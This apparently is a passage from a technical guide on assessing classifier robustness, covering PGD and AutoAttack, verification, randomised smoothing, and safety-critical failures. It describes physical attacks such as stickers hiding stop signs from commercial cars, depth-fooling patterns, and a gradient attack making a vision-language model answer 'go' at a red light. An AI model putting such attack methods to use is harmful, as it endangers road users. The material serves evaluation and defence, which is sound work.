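The L∞ radius was 16/255. Adding any restriction can only raise true robust accuracy, whether or not the excluded changes are safe. Muthukumar and colleagues take the higher figures as a sign that the second limit removes unsafe changes, but the figures alone don't show this. Their test caps the threat score at the same number, about 0.06, which is far below the danger mark of 1, so most of what the second limit excludes would count as safe by their own measure. The attack also searched under the L∞ limit alone and then adjusted its result to meet the second limit, so a search designed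 for both might have found more failures.

XCiT-L12 ranked last under the L∞ limit alone but above ViT-S-ConvStem under both limits together. As with the crossing curves, the choice of perturbation set can change which classifier appears more robust, so an assessor should fix the set before seeing the candidates' results.

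## Checking whether a classifier is robust

A local robustness check has three possible results. "Violated" means that the check found an input in the perturbation set that the classifier assigns to a different class. "Proved" means that no such input exists. "Undecided" means that the check ended without either result, for example because time ran out.

An attack can only return "violated" or "undecided" because, as Afzal and colleagues point out, failing to find an adversarial example doesn't guarantee that there is none. Researchers still count a correctly classified image as robust if the attack fails to change its classification, so the resulting robust accuracy is too high whenever the attack misses an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier may leave some inputs undecided. Counting only the images it proves robust gives a figure that is too low whenever an undecided image is in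 fact robust.

Together, the two kinds of check give a lower and an upper bound on the share of robust images. In the runway study, the verifier proved 235 of 1,097 images robust to noise of 0.05 and found violations for 325, so between 21% and 70% of the images are robust.

### Searching for a violation

Drawing random points from the perturbation set is a poor way to search it, and Casadio and colleagues discarded their near-perfect sampling scores as deceptive. Most attacks follow the gradient instead. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

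1. Start at the original input or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Run the network and compute the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the confidence in the true class.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which each input number must move to increase the loss.
4. Move every number by a fixed step α in that direction.
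5. Pull back any number that is now more than ε from its original value. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the class changes or the allotted steps run out.

For an L∞ radius, steps 3 to 5 amount to

$$x_{t+1} = x + \mathrm{clip}\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_t)) - x,\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big)$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x_t$ is the current one and $L$ is the loss. Images also need a second clip that keeps each pixel on the valid scale. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, uses 100 steps of about 2/255 for a radius of 8/255. A pixel can then reach the edge of its range in four or five steps, and the rest allow it to turn back if the slope changes.

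A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to attack by hand:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2 + 0.3$$

ReLU, the most common nonlinear function in such networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The predicted class stays the same as long as $s$ is positive. At the input (1, 0.5), both neurons output 0.5, so $s$ is 0.3.

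A small increase in $x_2$ lowers $h_1$ and raises $h_2$, so $s$ falls by twice that increase. Moving $x_1$ changes both neurons equally and does not change $s$. PGD therefore raises $x_2$. With ε = 0.2 and a step of 0.12, it first reaches $x_2 = 0.62$, where $s$ is 0.06. The next step would take $x_2$ to 0.74, but the projection limits it to 0.7. There $s$ is −0.1, so the attack has found a violation.

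With ε = 0.1, the first step overshoots, and the projection moves $x_2$ back to 0.6, where $s$ is 0.1. Every later step ends at the same point. The attack has failed, but this alone doesn't show that the network is robust at that radius.

On real networks, maximising the loss can lead PGD away from a violation. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image, both within 8/255 of the original. In the first, confidence in the true class drops to 30.25%, but the strongest rival has only 20.24%, so the class stays the same. In the second, the true class keeps 34.74%, but a rival reaches 57.45%, so the class changes. Cross-entropy is higher for the first version (1.196 against 1.057), so PGD favours it even though it is not a violation. Cross-entropy ignores how the remaining confidence is divided among the wrong classes, but the class changes only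 if one of them overtakes the true class. The attack that Liu and colleagues propose therefore maximises the strongest wrong class's lead over the true class.

### AutoAttack

An evaluator who runs several different attacks is less likely to miss an adversarial example. AutoAttack runs four, always with the same settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a loss based on differences between class scores. The third is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

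Fixed settings make results from different laboratories comparable and prevent developers from choosing a weak attack for their own model. RobustBench therefore ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, reports that a large study with AutoAttack showed that almost all of the evaluations in the original publications had overestimated robust accuracy.

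Reznik and colleagues list both kinds of result for their four ImageNet networks, on the same 1,000 images and at the same L∞ radius of 4/255:

| Network | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 63.9% | 62.3% |

PGD overestimated every network's accuracy under attack by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points compared with AutoAttack. Because the error varies between networks, subtracting a fixed amount from a PGD result can't correct it. The AutoAttack figures may also be too high.

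### Why attacks miss violations

A weak attack may take too few steps, start from only one point or use an unsuitable loss. The simplest sign of a weak attack is that robust accuracy keeps falling as the evaluator adds steps and starting points. The result is more credible once accuracy levels off, though it can level off at a value that is too high.

Two further checks can show that an attack is too weak. Robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because a larger perturbation set contains every violation in a smaller one. If the measured robust accuracy rises, the attack missed violations at the larger radius. At an L∞ radius of 0.5, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 10% on ten equally common classes, because every image can be changed to the same grey. If the measured robust accuracy at that radius is 30%, the attack has failed, and its results at smaller radii are suspect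 too.

Some defences hide the gradient without removing the violations. Suppose the two-neuron network first rounds each input to two decimal places. Its output is then piecewise constant, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. At ε = 0.2, PGD would find no violation, although $x_2 = 0.7$ still gives −0.1. Random guessing would do better here, because more than a tenth of the points in the perturbation set are violations.

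A white-box attacker has more information than a black-box attacker, so a properly designed white-box attack should do at least as well. A black-box attack that succeeds where a white-box attack fails is a warning sign that the white-box attack is poorly designed. *Auto-ART* includes this comparison among its preliminary checks, with a threshold of 0.15 for the gap between the two results.

Randomness can also disrupt the gradient by changing the slope on every run. RobustBench's rules call for defences that classify without randomness and without running an optimisation loop. According to RobustBench, other defences often make gradient attacks harder without substantially improving robustness, unless they come with a provable guarantee. The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence. For the rounding network, an attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding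 were absent, and PGD finds $x_2 = 0.7$ again.

An attack can also work perfectly and still leave out the changes that matter, because the evaluator tried only one radius or one distance. The robustness tests by Scionis and colleagues include CIFAR-10 networks trained for different distances. These are the robust accuracies under AutoAttack on 1,000 images, where L1 is the sum of all the changes to an image's values:

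| Trained for | L1 radius 12 | L2 radius 0.5 | L∞ radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| L2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| L1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| L0 (number of pixels) | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

A supplier of the first network could truthfully report 66.5%, and readers could not infer the 9.1% from that number. They could only notice that the report omits the other columns. The network trained for L0 ranks first of all 20 CIFAR-10 networks under that distance but has no robust accuracy at the standard L∞ radius.

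### A proof with two neurons

PGD failed to flip the two-neuron network at ε = 0.1, so the question there is still open. The simplest method of proof, interval bounds, computes the range of every quantity in turn. At this radius, $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is then between 0.3 and 0.7, and so is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing. The lowest possible score appears to be the smallest $h_1$ minus the largest $h_2$, plus 0.3:

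$$0.3 - 0.7 + 0.3 = -0.1$$

Since this bound is negative, the method can't rule out a violation. But the bound combines $h_1 = 0.3$, which requires $x_1 = 0.9$, with $h_2 = 0.7$, which requires $x_1 = 1.1$. No single input can produce both values, so the method hasn't found a violation either, and the result is "undecided".

An exact calculation keeps track of the shared inputs. As both neurons stay positive throughout the perturbation set, ReLU drops out and the score simplifies to

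$$s = (x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.3 = 1.3 - 2x_2$$

The score is lowest at the largest allowed $x_2$, 0.6, where it equals 0.1. This minimum is positive, which proves that the class stays the same for all of the infinitely many inputs in the set.

| ε | Interval bound on the lowest score | True lowest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Proved, even by intervals |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Proved by the exact calculation only |
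| 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Violated at $x_2 = 0.7$ |

The true lowest score at radius ε is 0.3 − 2ε, so the network is robust at this input for every radius below 0.15. The interval bound is 0.3 − 4ε, so it proves robustness only for radii below 0.075, half the true limit.

### From two neurons to real networks

Interval bounds get looser with each layer, until in a deep network they are useless. Better verifiers, like the exact calculation, express each neuron's limits as linear functions of the input, so that opposing effects can cancel. As Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) explain in *When to Trust AI*, a neuron whose input is always positive or always negative within the perturbation set behaves linearly and adds no error. If its input can have either sign, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier loses exactness because it has to enclose the bend in ReLU between two straight lines.

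For an input that ranges from $l$ (negative) to $u$ (positive), the upper line is

$$\frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's input. If $z$ ranges from −1 to 3, the line has a height of 0.75 at $z = 0$, although the neuron actually outputs 0 there. Thousands of such gaps can leave a robust network undecided.

A complete verifier closes the gaps by splitting the problem into cases. It considers an unstable neuron's input as positive in one case and negative in the other, so the neuron is linear in each. If a case is still undecided, the verifier splits another neuron. The method is practical because the verifier can skip every case that its bounds already prove. In the worst case, though, 30 unstable neurons give $2^{30}$ cases, more than a billion.

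With unlimited time, a complete verifier always returns "proved" or "violated". With a time limit it can end undecided like any other, and this can affect comparisons between networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for networks that had undergone certified training, which prepares a network for later proofs. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

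| Images and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Proved correct | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the narrower network has been proved robust on more images, but the wider one may just be harder to verify. If all the undecided images turned out to be robust, the narrower network would reach 72.62% and the wider one 74.61%. Someone who needs a guarantee should still prefer the narrower network, because robustness on the undecided images is unproved.

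### Can a proof be wrong?

Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample. A reported proof of robustness is harder to check, and verifiers can have bugs. The verification competition VNN-COMP therefore gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reported a violation must provide a valid counterexample. If it can't, the organisers treat the proof as correct.

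This rule catches a false proof only if some competitor finds a counterexample. Two of the 2026 benchmarks address that weakness. One consists of 100 logic puzzles rewritten as neural networks, with answers known in advance. The other includes counterexamples designed to be hard for attacks such as PGD to find, so any proof a verifier reports for those cases is known to be false.

Rounding is a subtler problem because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. At ε = 0.15, the lowest score of the two-neuron network is exactly 0, so a rounding error in the last digit determines whether a program reports it as positive or negative. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification by a small tolerance, so in principle both "proved" and "violated" could count as correct for the same problem.

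Since 2026, a counterexample has to lie exactly within the perturbation set. The organisers test it with one fixed version of the software. If the network's output misses the condition for a violation by at most 0.0001, the verifier that produced the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but still dependent on the software. A proof that the class holds with some margin is therefore more useful than a proof that it barely holds, since the chip inside a camera may round differently from the organisers' software.

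### A statistical guarantee for a modified classifier

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier around the original network without analysing the network's neurons. To classify an image, the new classifier makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common answer.

This makes abrupt flips impossible. If two images are close together, their clouds of noisy copies largely overlap, so the share of copies that receive a given class can differ only slightly. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and at least a share $p$ of noisy copies receives the leading class, that class is guaranteed to win within an L2 radius of

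$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and $p$ must be above 0.5. With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, an L2 ball of radius 0.32 contains an L∞ ball of radius only about 1.5/255.

The guarantee is statistical because nobody can try every possible noise pattern. An assessor estimates $p$ from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If that limit is correct with 99.9% probability, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. If a supplier installs the original network instead, perhaps because running it thousands of times per image is too slow, the certificate does not cover the installed system.

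Smoothing only requires running the network, so it works for networks far too large for a verifier. RobustBench cites Cohen and colleagues' 2019 work on smoothing as an example of a concrete provable guarantee.

### The largest safe radius of each input

All the checks so far start from a chosen radius. One can also find the largest radius at which a given input is safe, which is 0.15 for the two-neuron network at (1, 0.5). Bosman, Berger and colleagues call this radius the critical ε in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* and recommend studying its distribution over many inputs instead of a single robust accuracy.

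Suppose two classifiers each have a robust accuracy of 60% at a radius of 0.05, keeping 600 of 1,000 test images correct. Most of these 600 images have a critical ε between 0.05 and 0.06 for the first classifier, and between 0.1 and 0.2 for the second. If inputs can change by up to 0.07 in use, the first classifier loses most of its guarantees and the second hardly any. The distribution of critical ε shows this difference in advance, along with which inputs are closest to a flip. It also gives the robust accuracy at any radius, which is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right and whose critical ε is at least that radius.

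A verifier can find the critical ε by repeatedly halving a range that contains it. For the two-neuron network, the search might start with the range from 0 to 0.32. The verifier finds a counterexample at radius 0.16 and proves robustness at 0.08, 0.12 and 0.14, so the critical ε lies between 0.14 and 0.16. On real networks, some of these checks never finish. Bosman and colleagues therefore check several radii in parallel and stop any check that another result makes unnecessary. For example, a proof at 0.12 also proves robustness at every smaller radius.

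Researchers examined 12 networks for handwritten digits, using images that the networks classified correctly. For 11 of them, a statistical test found no discrepancy between the robustness radii and a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii form a bell curve. The lack of a discrepancy is fairly weak evidence for the exact shape. A log-normal distribution has a long tail of very robust inputs that pulls up the mean, so the radius that 95% of inputs exceed is more useful for a safety decision.

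The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly, which is some evidence that they carry over to new images of the same kind. Inputs that were fragile in one network also tended to be fragile in others, but some images that fooled one network after a small change needed a much larger one to fool another. Replacing the classifier can therefore protect some fragile inputs, though probably not all.

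The method takes a lot of computation. On some networks for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, complete verification took too long to give dependable distributions. Attacks can serve as a rough substitute. The smallest change an attack finds that flips the label is an upper limit on an input's critical ε, and the largest radius proved safe is a lower limit.

### Attack results in 2026

In *VanillaBench*, a survey of RobustBench models by Bunzel (2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ radius of 8/255 and 93.6% on clean inputs. Its accuracy under attack is only slightly above the 74% of Bartoldson and colleagues. The average over all 98 models in this test is 53.44%. The newest model dates from 2024, so a later one may have done better.

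On ImageNet, the best results are about 62% at half that radius, 4/255. Swin-L, in the table above, reached 62.3%. Because the radius, image size and number of classes all differ, the lower number does not mean that robustness is harder to achieve on ImageNet by exactly this margin.

These are upper estimates of robust accuracy. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested how much AutoAttack misses. They used minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change to an image that changes the classifier's prediction, instead of trying one fixed radius. One run therefore estimates robust accuracy at every radius. They combined several such attacks into an ensemble and kept the smallest successful change found for each image. They used a greedy procedure to divide a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image among the attacks, counting each forward or backward pass through the network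 as one query.

They built the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. At the L2 radii that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10 and a radius of 3 for ImageNet, the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13, with robust accuracies 1.5 percentage points lower on average. For one ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble, so at least 48 of the 1,000 images withstood AutoAttack but not the ensemble.

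For L∞, by contrast, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 networks at the standard radii, and AutoAttack's figures were 0.2 points lower on average. These attacks are therefore unlikely to lower the well-known L∞ results much. However, they all need gradients, so they can't reveal a defence that hides its gradients. Scionis and colleagues also judge each attack against the best result from their own pool, and the true minimum may be lower.

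More queries can only lower an attack's estimate of robustness, so a new model can sometimes be ruled out before testing is complete. If it looks less robust at every radius after 4,000 queries than an established model does after 12,000, testing it further can't reverse the result. If it looks more robust after 4,000 queries, the comparison is not yet settled, because the remaining queries may find smaller input changes that flip its classification.

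### Proofs in 2026 and the size of the networks

VNN-COMP 2026 ranked 13 verifiers. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with case splitting on a graphics processor, came first, as it had from 2021 to 2023. Vibecheck came second and PyRAT third. The ranking measures how many of the competition's problems a program solves within the time limits, so it is weak evidence of whether a given program can handle a particular buyer's network.

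The robust accuracy that verifiers can prove is still far below the accuracy measured under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified networks in the competition report have a proved accuracy of about 35%, while the best model reaches 75% under AutoAttack. These figures come from different networks, so violations missed by the attack can't explain the gap. For the CNN-7 network at 8/255, the verifier left only 1.34% of the images undecided, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. Training a network so that proofs succeed currently lowers its accuracy a great deal, and the networks that are most robust under attack are too hard to verify.

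The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but its inclusion does not show that verifiers can prove networks of that size robust. The problems set for VGG-16 range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, which is far harder to verify. A proof for one pixel would not cover faint noise over the whole image.

The designers of other benchmarks also simplified the task. Many recent image classifiers use vision transformers, but the two in the benchmarks have only two or three layers and a clean accuracy of about 60%, and the radius is 1/255. The object detector is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller core. In a benchmark on camera movement, a typical shift is a hundredth of a millimetre.

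Network size is therefore only one of the limits on verification. A larger radius makes more neurons unstable, and ordinary training leaves more of them unstable than certified training does. One CIFAR-100 network in the competition is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard network with about 11 million parameters. Its designers used a simple kind of bound during training and later removed the images that the same kind of bound could already verify, which implies that proofs exist for at least some images at this size.

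Bosman and colleagues state that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters. Randomised smoothing can still give a statistical guarantee of robustness for these networks. Without it, the owner has only attack results. A successful attack shows that the network is fragile, but the network may still be fragile if every attack fails.

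## Judging the harm of a flip in safety-critical systems

Whether a robustness violation can hurt anyone depends on which class replaces which, what the system then does, how long the wrong answer lasts, and what else could correct it in time.

### From a flip to an accident

Suppose a car brakes by itself at stop signs and its camera takes 20 pictures a second. At 30 mph, it covers the last 50 metres before a sign in 3.7 seconds, which gives the classifier about 75 pictures. If the classifier misreads one of them as a speed limit sign, the error lasts a twentieth of a second and the car can still stop, but if it misreads all 75, the car drives into the junction unless the driver, a map or another sensor intervenes. A local robustness check covers a single picture, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

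The same questions apply to other systems:

| Flip | Likely response | What might still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign → speed limit | The car keeps going | The driver, a map, a later picture |
| Speed limit → stop sign | The car brakes for no reason | The distance to the car behind |
| Faulty satellite part → normal | Nobody on the ground gets a warning | Later measurements, while the part still works |
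| Normal satellite part → faulty | Engineers investigate | The engineers' own analysis |
| Infected blood cell → healthy | The patient may go untreated | Other cells in the sample, a second test |
| Healthy blood cell → infected | The patient may get unneeded treatment | A second test |

A safeguard helps only if the change that fools the classifier doesn't also defeat the safeguard. If the classifier fails once in 100 cases and an independent sensor also fails once in 100, they fail together once in 10,000. But a second camera pointed at the same sticker and using a similar network is not independent, so the two may fail together nearly as often as one does alone.

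### Why flips need separate counts

Robust accuracy gives every flip the same weight. Suppose two classifiers get all of 1,000 unaltered images right, of which 100 show a hazard and 900 a clear road. A complete verifier then finds these flips:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards that can flip to "clear" | 20 | 5 |
| Clear roads that can flip to "hazard" | 30 | 95 |
| Robust accuracy | 95% | 90% |

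If a missed hazard does $w$ times as much harm as a false alarm, A's total is $20w + 30$ and B's is $5w + 95$. B is the safer choice whenever $w$ is above about 4.3, although its robust accuracy is lower. An assessor therefore doesn't need an exact price for an accident, only a judgement on whether a miss is at least four or five times as bad. (The counts show possible flips, not expected accidents.)

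False alarms also cause harm. A car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind it, and people who receive too many false warnings may start to ignore the real ones.

With more than two classes, a standard robustness check can miss the most dangerous flip, because a verifier usually stops at its first counterexample. For the runway classifier, that might be a person labelled "vehicle", even though another change within the same radius gets the person labelled "no object". Finding the second flip takes a separate query that names the dangerous class, which is a check of targeted local robustness. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, give the example of a classifier that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast. A targeted check can prove that no small change makes it label a fast-reacting driver "slow".

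They treat that flip as the worst case, but which flip is worst depends on what the car does with the label. If the car hands over control only to drivers predicted to react fast, labelling a slow driver "fast" is the more dangerous mistake. The system's designers need to settle which mistake is worse before anyone chooses the property to verify.

Attack success rates have the same weakness as robust accuracy. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, defines the rate as the share of inputs that a model misclassifies after the change. This combines missed diseases with false alarms and includes inputs the model misclassified before the change.

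### Stickers on stop signs

The best-known physical attack on a classifier comes from Eykholt and colleagues, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017). They designed black and white stickers to make a classifier label a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". A pattern that works in one photograph may fail from another angle, so they optimised the stickers over many photographs taken at different distances, angles and brightnesses. They also shaped the stickers like graffiti, which people tend to ignore, and used only colours that a printer can reproduce.

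Their main classifier distinguished 17 American road signs and had an accuracy of 91%. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away. Stickers resembling abstract art caused the classifier to output "Speed Limit 45" for all 15 photographs. Stickers spelling "LOVE" and "HATE" did so for 10. Of the other five photographs, four were still labeled "Stop" and one was labeled "Yield", a less dangerous error because a car should still slow down at a yield sign.

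The classifier's confidence in these mistakes ranged from 37% to 79% with the abstract stickers, so a system that rejected every answer below 80% would have accepted none of the 15 wrong answers. The same threshold would not have caught every mistake caused by a full-size printed poster with a fainter pattern, where confidence in the wrong class reached 93%. Such a system also needs a safe response for when it rejects an answer.

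For the road test, Eykholt and colleagues mounted a phone on a car and drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away. They classified every tenth frame. The abstract stickers caused the intended error in 84.8% of these frames, enough for the wrong label to win a majority vote over the approach. However, the car didn't act on the classifier's answers, and the team cropped each frame to the sign before classifying it. A car has to find the sign in the whole scene, which is the job of a detector. Other researchers soon replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), and Eykholt's group then extended its method to the YOLO detector.

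In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car in real driving conditions.

### What carried over to commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024; presented at NDSS 2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general. They used four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs; one recognised both.

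The attacks tried to hide the sign, so that the car would display nothing. Nobody outside the manufacturers has access to the cars' networks, so Wang and colleagues computed the stickers on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped that they would also work on the cars. They recreated three published methods, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. With five pairs of car and sign, each method had ten chances:

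| Method | Success on other networks, as first published | Success on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two that succeeded, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The method with the best published record failed in every combination, although it had reportedly fooled a commercial car.

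A high success rate on research networks is therefore a poor guide to what happens on a particular car, where an attack may work less often or more often. Despite the 6.67% figure, two cheap stickers hid a stop sign from the vulnerable car every time.

The failures are also less conclusive than they seem, because each combination had only three runs. Three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). The tests took place on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to travel 50 metres, which gives it six times as long to detect a sign as at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they treat one model as representative of every model its brand sells.

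### Why the car's memory matters

Wang and colleagues suspect that one reason for the failures is how cars store detected signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops a missing object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

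To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, one success is enough. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent moments, the chances are

$$P(\text{hide}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{invent}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose a sticker has a $p$ = 50% chance of fooling the classifier in each of $n$ = 5 pictures. If the pictures are independent, hiding a sign, which requires fooling the classifier in all five, succeeds 3.1% of the time, while inventing a sign, which requires fooling it in at least one, succeeds 96.9% of the time. Neighbouring pictures of the same sticker resemble each other, so they aren't independent and the true gap is probably smaller.

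In outdoor measurements where the attacker had full access to the network, RP2 hid the stop sign 56.8% of the time, averaged over distances up to 30 metres. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the attack's success rate fell to 6.6%. The attack worked almost every time at 20 metres and beyond, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, so the detector usually recognised the sign at close range.

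A car may recognise a stop sign before passing it but too late to stop. At 30 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard needs about 20 metres to stop. If it first recognises the sign at 10 metres, it crosses the stop line, but a calculation that only checks whether the car recognised the sign before passing it counts the attack as a failure. A safety assessment should instead check whether the car recognised the sign while it could still stop.

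Memory also can't explain all the results on real cars. The one car without memory resisted every attack, while the car that failed to detect a stop sign had it. Differences between the cars' networks and the public ones are another likely cause.

A recognition system that remembers the signs it has detected misses fewer real signs but reports more false ones. Against systems with this memory, the SIB attack has an estimated success rate of 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for making the system detect a false one, averaged over six public detectors that the attacker had not used. If a false stop sign triggers emergency braking, a designer who counts only missed signs will overlook the main risk.

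### Errors in distance

A car can recognise an obstacle correctly and still brake at the wrong time because it misjudges the distance. Stereo cameras estimate distance by finding the same point in two pictures taken side by side. The horizontal shift between its two positions is the disparity $d$, and the distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the gap between the cameras. With $f$ = 1,000 and $B$ = 0.12 metres, a shift of 12 pixels means a distance of 10 metres. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match almost equally well. The system may then place the object at 15 or 7.5 metres.

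*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes an attack in which researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The car behind perceived part of the vehicle as closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. The team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, using simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site. Rampazzi points out that striped fences and similar objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

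The pattern causes an error in the estimated distance to the car without changing the label "car". A proof that the label stays the same wouldn't rule out this error, even though it causes the same needless braking as a falsely detected stop sign.

Not every repeated pattern works. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a simple repeated pattern gave an estimate of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The Florida team says that a small pattern can be enough if placed strategically, so layout and position probably matter more than repetition alone. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) used a more elaborate texture that covers an object and blends it into the background. It also tested the misleading images on a complete driving system, which missed obstacles and planned faulty paths. This is stronger evidence of danger than a wrong distance alone, because the later stages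 of the system did not correct the error.

A second camera isn't always a safeguard. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a commercial stereo pair with a scratched cover over one camera only. The combined distance estimate was still wrong, since it depends on matching the two pictures. Glare-removal software didn't solve the problem, and one program also removed real headlights from the picture.

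### A changed answer to "stop or go"

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can also serve as classifiers. In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrated an attack on one such model, PaliGemma 2. Before the attack, the model correctly answered "stop" when shown a picture of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go.

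Like PGD, the attack follows the gradient, but it raises the score of the word "go" relative to "stop". After 4 of 20 steps, "stop" still led 13.1 to 11.8. By step 8, "go" led 13.3 to 9.1, and by step 20 it led 13.7 to 5.6. A softmax over only these two final scores gives "go" a probability of 99.97%.

NVIDIA also made the model answer "eject". A conventional classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can produce any word, including ones the designers never planned for. The effect depends on how the surrounding program handles the answer. A car programmed to move only on an exact "go" would stay at the light, while one programmed to stop only on an exact "stop" would drive through it.

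The attacker needed the complete model, the wording of the question and control over the picture's pixels. NVIDIA then confined the changes to a white square, to imitate a sticker, but found the result so sensitive to position and lighting that it would be unlikely to work on a real road. The demonstration covers one image and one question, and didn't involve a vehicle. It is a good reason not to let such a model control the brakes by itself, but it doesn't measure how often the model would fail.

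### A satellite's reaction wheels

Satellites turn by speeding up or slowing down heavy wheels inside them. If a wheel fails, nobody can go up to repair it, and the mission may end. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, examined software that checks a wheel's speed and friction for early signs of failure. It distinguishes four anomalies, A to D, each with three levels of urgency. Missing an anomaly can end the mission, while a false alarm wastes the ground staff's time. A wrong urgency level falls between these two in severity, because the warning still arrives but may get the wrong priority.

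On unaltered data, the software recognised 99.6% of anomalies as anomalies of some kind, and 97.1% of its alarms were justified. It was less reliable at judging urgency, for example labelling 14.4% of the most urgent D cases as medium.

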